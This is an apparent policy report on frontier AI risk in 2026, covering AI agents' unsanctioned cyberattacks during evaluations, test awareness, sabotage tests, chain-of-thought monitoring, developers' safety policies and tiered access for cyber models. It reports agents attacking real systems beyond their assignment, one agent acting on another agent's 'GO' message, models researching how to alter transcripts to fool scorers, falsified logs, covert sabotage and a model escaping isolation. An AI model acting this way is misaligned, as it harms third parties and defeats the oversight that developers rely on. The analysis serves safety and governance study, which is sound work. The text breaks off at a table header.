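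Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One held back at first, but went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. The formula above treats every task as separate, but here hundreds of agents influenced each other and the harm came as one large event, which is a kind of risk that an average can hide.

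The attack is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it may look, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the research model was well aligned. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and training then reinforced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The attack shows how much damage a capable model can do when it behaves badly, but not that a better-behaved model is riskier.

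OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. In the most serious case, the model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company providing the test environment.

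The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed either. Almost nothing was caught for about three months, although a public software registry removed one malicious package within about an hour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while running 122 attempts at cyber tasks with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

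Scientific American reports that some of the actions involved sending malicious files to real people. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The person, a software maintainer, rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped containment.

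Mythos 5 fits Anthropic's argument better than OpenAI's research model does. In behavioural tests, Anthropic had found it about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, yet it took most of the unsanctioned actions. The number of such actions isn't a fair way to rank the seven models, though, because an agent has to be capable and persistent to get as far as contacting a stranger, and a weaker model might have failed before reaching that point.

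AISI later looked for this kind of behaviour in a full simulation, where no outsider could be hurt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because both models faced the same kind of test, this comparison is better than any based on the accidents. It still mixes willingness with ability, because Sol may have tried and failed more often. That distinction makes little difference to the people attacked, but it matters for working out whether alignment is getting better or worse.

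### Why good test results count for less

Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for this by examining the model's internal activity as well as its written output. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that this happened most in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as tests of whether a model resists shutdown.

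Anthropic thinks 29% is low enough, given its other evidence, to trust its overall assessment. It had not used the method on earlier models, so the figure does not show that test recognition is rising. But the tests cannot directly show what the model does when it is sure nobody is testing it, which is what an evaluator most wants to know.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test, with worse results. In one of the three break-ins, Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. A model that has learned to expect tests may behave unusually well during them and still be too careless in real use.

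Tests can also miss the situations in which a model fails. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent, a step it had not taken with earlier models. The checks found no sign of consistent hidden goals, and the recommendation was to go ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to imitate in tests.

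AISI also tested Mythos Preview for sabotage of safety research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model did not start sabotage on its own, but when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued about twice as often as its predecessors, and in most of those cases it did so covertly. Evaluators would have missed this behavior if they had tested only whether the model starts sabotage.

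### Can people still see what a model is doing?

If tests are less reliable, developers have to rely more on watching the model at work. They do this mainly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI has reported that its models become harder to monitor as they improve. Anthropic says in its risk report that it has little confidence that any frontier model's chain of thought is a complete and accurate account of its reasoning.

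Anthropic makes the narrower claim that if a model's written reasoning does not mention something, the model is probably not reasoning about it at length, because models need to write out long, step-by-step reasoning to do it well. A complicated plot should therefore leave traces in the text, but a simple one might not. Anthropic concedes that a model might, for example, be able to do deliberately poor work without much written reasoning.

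Two of Anthropic's findings weaken even the narrower claim. On one test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which is still low. Anthropic also found that in about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, the software that scored the model had access to its reasoning by mistake. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well instead of candid reasoning, though Anthropic does not know whether the effect was significant.

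Records of a model's actions can be unreliable too. In the Hugging Face attack, agents researched how to alter their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsifications it saw were small in scale.

OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring than these findings might suggest. Its reasoning monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor on this type of behaviour. The estimate may not apply to a future incident that involves different behaviour.

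Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much protection in practice, because detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising an alarm across millions. The second task gets harder as models behave better. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If a hundred transcripts contain real misbehaviour, reviewers face about ten false alarms for each real one. If better alignment cuts the hundred to one, they face about a thousand. Misbehaviour is then much rarer, but reviewers are more likely to dismiss a real case as another false alarm.

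Anthropic's risk ratings have moved in the direction this would suggest. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low" and the risk from the later Opus 5.5 "low", one step worse. These labels do not show how large the step is or what caused it. A rating can worsen because the company has become less sure of its evidence, even if the newer model behaves no worse. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links part of Anthropic's assessment to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

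### Reasons to doubt that the risk is growing

The summer's incidents all happened in tests of hacking ability, where developers remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Customers do not get the models in that state. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. In the worked example above, a further hundredfold fall in the rate would more than cancel the twelvefold rise in harm. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked its models' actions in these incidents.

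These are the companies' own estimates, and OpenAI's concerns a single test. They also apply only when the safeguards are on. Developers will keep running tests without safeguards to find out what new models can do, and the newest models usually go through such tests before anyone understands them well. The AWS outage was also unrelated to testing.

Many of the failures were also ordinary security failures. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI failed to act on these and other signs. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar well-known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

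Better security would have helped, and both companies have tightened theirs since. But security is already part of the formula, because it largely determines the share not caught. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which a less capable model would probably not have found. As a company's models get better at finding such flaws, it has to improve its defences just to remain equally secure.

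The most hopeful possibility is that alignment will improve faster than exposure grows. The three Claude models that broke into real systems offer a little evidence for this. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 talked itself out of the right conclusion. The newest, an unreleased research model, realised that it had compromised a real company and stopped without being told to. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and even the newest model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one before it stopped.

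One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Future models could fail in ways that are harder to notice, and a year without noticed failures would then be poor evidence of safety.

How much exposure grows depends partly on how the model is used, so it need not grow thirtyfold or at any other fixed rate. Anthropic advised the first outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. Following that advice lowers the severity of possible harm without changing the model. A company can also delegate fewer tasks or check more of them, but it then loses some of the time savings that made the model worth using.

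## How do developers' own safety policies work?

Developers write their safety policies in advance, as rules of the form "if a model can do X, we must have safeguards Y in place before we go further". They do this because they can choose precautions most freely before they know how capable their next model is. Once the model exists, each week spent on precautions costs them sales.

### From a threat to a safeguard

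Suppose a developer worries that a chatbot could help an amateur make a known virus. Under a typical policy, the developer would follow six steps.

1. Name the threat, including who might cause the harm and what they lack at present.
2. Set a capability threshold, for example that the model gives substantial help to someone with an undergraduate science degree.
3. Test the model, usually with its safeguards off, to see what it can do.
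4. Decide whether it has crossed the threshold. Test results rarely settle this, so someone needs the authority to decide.
5. Apply the safeguards attached to that threshold, such as classifiers that block questions about growing viruses and better protection of the weights against theft. If they aren't ready, stop.
6. Review the decision when the model, its tools or the evidence changes.

The rule depends on what a model can do rather than on harm it has already done, because once harm can be measured, it is too late to prevent. The drawback is that capability is only one part of risk, as the calculations on delegation and monitoring showed.

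The UK government's guide for AI companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, calls this approach "responsible capability scaling". It recommends that companies commit to specific measures at each threshold and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those measures are not in place. A policy that did not provide for a pause would only describe what the company hopes to do.

Companies' policies have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, internal and external oversight, and procedures for updating the policy. Companies also say they will try to bring out a model's full ability in testing. A model that fails a hacking test because testers gave it no way to run code may still be dangerous to release, since a customer could provide one.

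### GPT-6 Astra, from August to September

OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through these steps in four weeks, though not strictly in order. The threat was a cyberattack, and the threshold was the Critical level, at which a model can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws without human direction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level.

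OpenAI added safeguards because it could not rule out that Astra met the definition, which is a weaker finding than concluding that it did. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Acting on doubt is sensible when tests are imprecise, but it makes the threshold depend partly on how much doubt the company will accept.

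The safeguards began before the final decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from 7 August OpenAI applied new monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring uses activation classifiers, programs that read a model's internal signals as it produces each token, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers.

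On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the highest level in its safety policy (*Path to Astra*), and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. The classification therefore affected how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent its release.

### Anthropic's policy, from 2023 to 2026

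Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level was a set of technical and operational measures, and more capable models required higher levels. ASL-2 covered the models of that time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

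Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment covered training as well as deployment, so without those measures Anthropic would have to stop developing a dangerous model even if it planned to keep the model in-house.

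Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Inadequate safeguards used to be enough to require a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic now separates from the measures it will take alone, and includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

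Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot meet the higher safety levels alone. It cites a RAND report that found robust protection of model weights against state-backed attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that governments have acted slowly on AI safety and that politics has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. If only the most careful company stops, the others carry on, and the world may be no safer.

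The objection is that the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the promise is most likely to be needed. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a race is close, and in a close race nobody has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, they could all continue with inadequate safeguards while following their policies. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

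Anthropic's reasoning seems strongest for security. A company that promised to keep out a foreign intelligence service when nobody knows how to do it would probably break the promise or reinterpret the threshold. The reasoning is weaker for the decision to keep training, because any company can stop training on its own, though it can't make the pause useful by itself.

The newer policy names some thresholds by the threat they address. CB-1 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns help to more expert and better-funded groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.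 So a model can give dangerous people significant help without crossing the CB-2 threshold, depending on the kind of help.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for the automation of AI research. The latest of these changes probably came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A company should correct a poorly set threshold, and publishing the change lets outsiders object, but it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it can change as its models approach it.

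The if-then rule has become looser at the threshold for automated research. It used to require safeguards to be in place, but now requires Anthropic to work towards them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it intends to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but also that the goals are not hard commitments.

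The value of a roadmap goal depends on its wording. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security. Anthropic recorded it as achieved on 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and replaced it with more detailed goals. Meeting the original goal only required starting the projects, which is much easier than making the weights secure.

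A more demanding goal was for Anthropic to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, that would at least match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Outsiders could in principle repeat that comparison, but Anthropic assessed its own work.

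Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out the dangers from its models and why it thinks they are under control. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has the final say on a new model's risk, but version 3.2, of 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly, but these changes do not let it block a release.

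Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing. This evidence is thin, because the Swedish article is AI-written and based on the headline and opening lines of a Financial Times story. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Changing the policy's wording wouldn't resolve their complaint, because rules for what a company does once it reaches a dangerous capability don't address whether it should be racing to reach it.

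### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in December 2023 and substantially revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

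OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development. In the 2025 text, OpenAI left the Critical safeguards mostly unspecified and said it would halt further development until it had specified them.

Some of the thresholds are unusually concrete. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This can be measured, at least roughly, but only after the acceleration has lasted months. OpenAI therefore also uses an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist,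 though whether a model meets that description is much more a matter of opinion.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI has a clause about competitors that is older than Anthropic's. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

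The argument for this clause is about marginal risk, since withholding help protects few people if criminals can already get it elsewhere. That reasoning works well for a chatbot answering questions about known weapons but poorly for loss of control, because a rival's badly contained model doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. The requirement to stay safer than the competitor also permits a slow decline, in which each company remains slightly safer than the worst one as that company's standards fall.

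In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework treats loss of control as a separate risk, defined partly as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But it applies mainly to models released outside OpenAI, and to internal models only in some cases. The Preparedness Framework covers development at the Critical level but does not track loss of control as a separate category. The two documents might therefore not fully cover a model that escaped during training.

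On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by early December. On 10 November, the latest items on its *Safety* page included a tool for stopping research jobs and a cybersecurity model, but no new framework. OpenAI has published guidelines on training and an account of its current practices, so outsiders know a fair amount about those practices but not which of them it will be bound to keep.

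### Google DeepMind's policy

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the same logic with different names. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, much as its competitors' do. They also cover harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google runs "early warning" tests with alert thresholds set below the dangerous level, so that quickly improving models don't reach that level unnoticed between tests. It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the levels, and for advanced research abilities it extends these reviews to large internal deployments. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has linked its precautions to what others do, because some measures bring little benefit if only one company adopts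 them.

### Safety cases and training

Under a threshold policy, a developer checks whether a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that what it is about to do is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. The company still has to decide what is unacceptable, but missing evidence counts against going ahead.

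OpenAI adopted part of this approach on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and reward. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

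Six weeks later, in November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests to the model fail too.

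OpenAI could only aspire to produce a safety case in September, so the version required for routine research jobs in November is probably much thinner. It is unlikely to run to the thousands of pages that an aircraft maker might produce. A thin safety case is still useful, because the researcher has to write down what could go wrong and someone else gets a chance to refuse.

Anthropic's August risk report gives a better idea of what a full argument looks like, although the company does not call it a safety case. One of the eight main claims in the part on misaligned models is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, these models' own training, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic words each of the four claims more cautiously, as "unlikely"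 or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to all fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a hidden harmful goal and each line of evidence had a one in three chance of missing it. If those chances were independent, all four would miss it only once in 81 cases (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). But if one thing could fool all four, such as a model behaving well whenever it suspects a test, the chance of missing the goal could be as high as one in three. A reviewer should therefore look hardest for weaknesses that all four share. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, since its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

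The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. This review may catch gaps in the argument, but it cannot count as independent because the assessment is about whether such models can be trusted.

### Four layers over three stages

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its fullest account of how it guards against a model's risks from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, OpenAI uses four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI expects any one layer to fail at times and relies on the others to limit the damage.

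The balance between layers changes as the model moves through three stages, with a safety review before each move.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

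During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, because the models have not finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. Researchers also sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

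In an incident on 20 September, the layers worked, but with a delay. A model in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed, but monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. Control Room can shorten the time between an order to stop and the stop itself, but not the time someone spends deciding. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

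OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. Staff can give the model access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's source code and internal systems. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of real programming work to see how it behaves. It also turns on the same classifiers that the public version uses against cyber and biological misuse. When staff use OpenAI's programming agent, a second system must normally check risky actions.

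After release, a model gains more users, and some will try to make it do harm. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models, and it looks across several accounts for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. If a safeguard fails, any employee can propose that the company disclose the incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same document, adds that OpenAI expects safety cases to slow its releases but give it more confidence in them. Accepting slower releases is a real sacrifice. Still, the document describes practices, which OpenAI can change more quietly than a published commitment.

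### Weaknesses in the design

The threshold definitions rely heavily on judgement. Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, yet OpenAI classified the model as Critical. A company in more of a hurry could have used the same finding to argue that Astra fell short of "well-defended systems". A numerical threshold, such as a score of 80% on a named test, would leave less room for judgement. But models soon reach the maximum score on most tests, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Some judgement is unavoidable, so it matters that both companies leave it to their own staff.

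Timing is a more serious problem. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs access to it, so safeguards at release are a reasonable defence against misuse. But a model can get out of control as soon as it is running. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. Anthropic's August report treats misaligned models as less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company.

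OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July the company had not rated any model Critical. Its monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters. An if-then rule that ties safeguards to a model's abilities fails when the developer underestimates those abilities. The newer approach of isolating and monitoring every frontier model from the start is better because it depends less on estimating a model's abilities correctly.

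Bollinger and colleagues see another gap between laboratory tests and use in a real organisation, where a model runs alongside old software it was not tested with and is used by staff who do not fully understand it. They also doubt that learning from experience, which works for most technologies, is safe here, because a loss of control may be irreversible. That is a reason to count near misses such as the September incident as evidence that a policy needs changing, even when nobody was hurt.

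Finally, the policies set thresholds for danger but none for benefit. Suppose releasing a model would let attackers do $2 billion of extra damage and let defenders prevent $5 billion. A policy based only on the damage from attackers would favour withholding the model, even though releasing it would prevent a net $3 billion of damage. Anthropic faced this kind of decision with Mythos Preview, and it had no rule for how many hospitals or software maintainers should get the model, or for when withholding it from them would do more harm than good.

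Adding an estimate of benefits would carry its own danger, because benefits are easy to exaggerate and the developer making the estimate would earn money from the release. A rule that considers only risks is cruder but harder to argue away. It works better for biological weapons than for cybersecurity, where defenders have more to gain from access.

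## Can access be limited to defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI limit who can use their strongest cyber models to try to keep the benefits without the dangers. This tiered access works only if vetted security teams fix their software before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere.

### How tiered access works

Suppose a water company wants to know whether a stranger could open its valves over the internet. A public model would probably refuse to help, because the same request from a stranger would be the start of an attack. The company applies to the developer, proves its identity and shows it has authority over the systems it wants to test. The developer removes some restrictions from the company's account, monitors the account, and can withdraw access if the work goes beyond what they agreed.

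Anthropic lets vetted users work on exploiting vulnerabilities, but it blocks ransomware development and mass data theft for everyone, according to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's verification programme.

Since 6 October 2026 Anthropic has offered three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes:

- The Defense tier covers protective work on computer systems, such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
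- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them. Only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

Developers also offer more limited access, in which customers see what a model finds but cannot give it instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code this way. A customer learns about flaws in the code it submits but can't direct the model to break into a network. The customer presumably can't ask follow-up questions either, which a skilled security team would want to do.

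### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to use Mythos Preview to protect their own systems and the open-source software they relied on, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

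The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, its 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of those who would need access.

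A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners and the US government, according to Business Today (2026), and cost the same as the public version, Fable 5. When a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, Anthropic passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

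Passing requests to a weaker model is gentler than refusing them. A student who asks how encryption works still gets an answer, and an attacker gets less help. But the 5% figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so security researchers are probably switched to the weaker model far more often.

At first, Anthropic told users about the switch unless they seemed to be using the model's answers to train another model. AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible two days after release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

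Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest restricted model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Vetting is therefore becoming a bigger obstacle than price, at least for organisations with staff who can act on the results.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI introduced its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August. According to The Hacker News (2026), approved users of Daybreak Blue get general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer guardrails, for work such as investigating incidents and managing vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models that OpenAI trains specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it is hurrying to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use AI at scale (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber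 Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, according to figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

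These are mostly OpenAI's own results, and outsiders have done little to verify them. Reports also differ on how many of the flaws now have fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all of them. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. The second account is more likely, since few projects could review and release hundreds of patches so quickly.

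OpenAI monitors how customers use GPT-6 Cyber, checks whether the model's actions match what each user is authorised to do, and by default accepts requests only from approved networks. OpenAI also reports that, in tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its assignment in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. However, the model's training included a simulation of the summer's attack on Hugging Face, so it may do better on tests that resemble that attack than in unfamiliar situations.

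### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the victim's browser. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

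Later totals are much larger. CNA reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source code added 5,500 by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. CNA does not report how many of the 129,000 have been fixed, which matters more to the public than the number found.

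The best public evidence on fixes covers open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a dashboard of the vulnerabilities it reports to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Anthropic's count of open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
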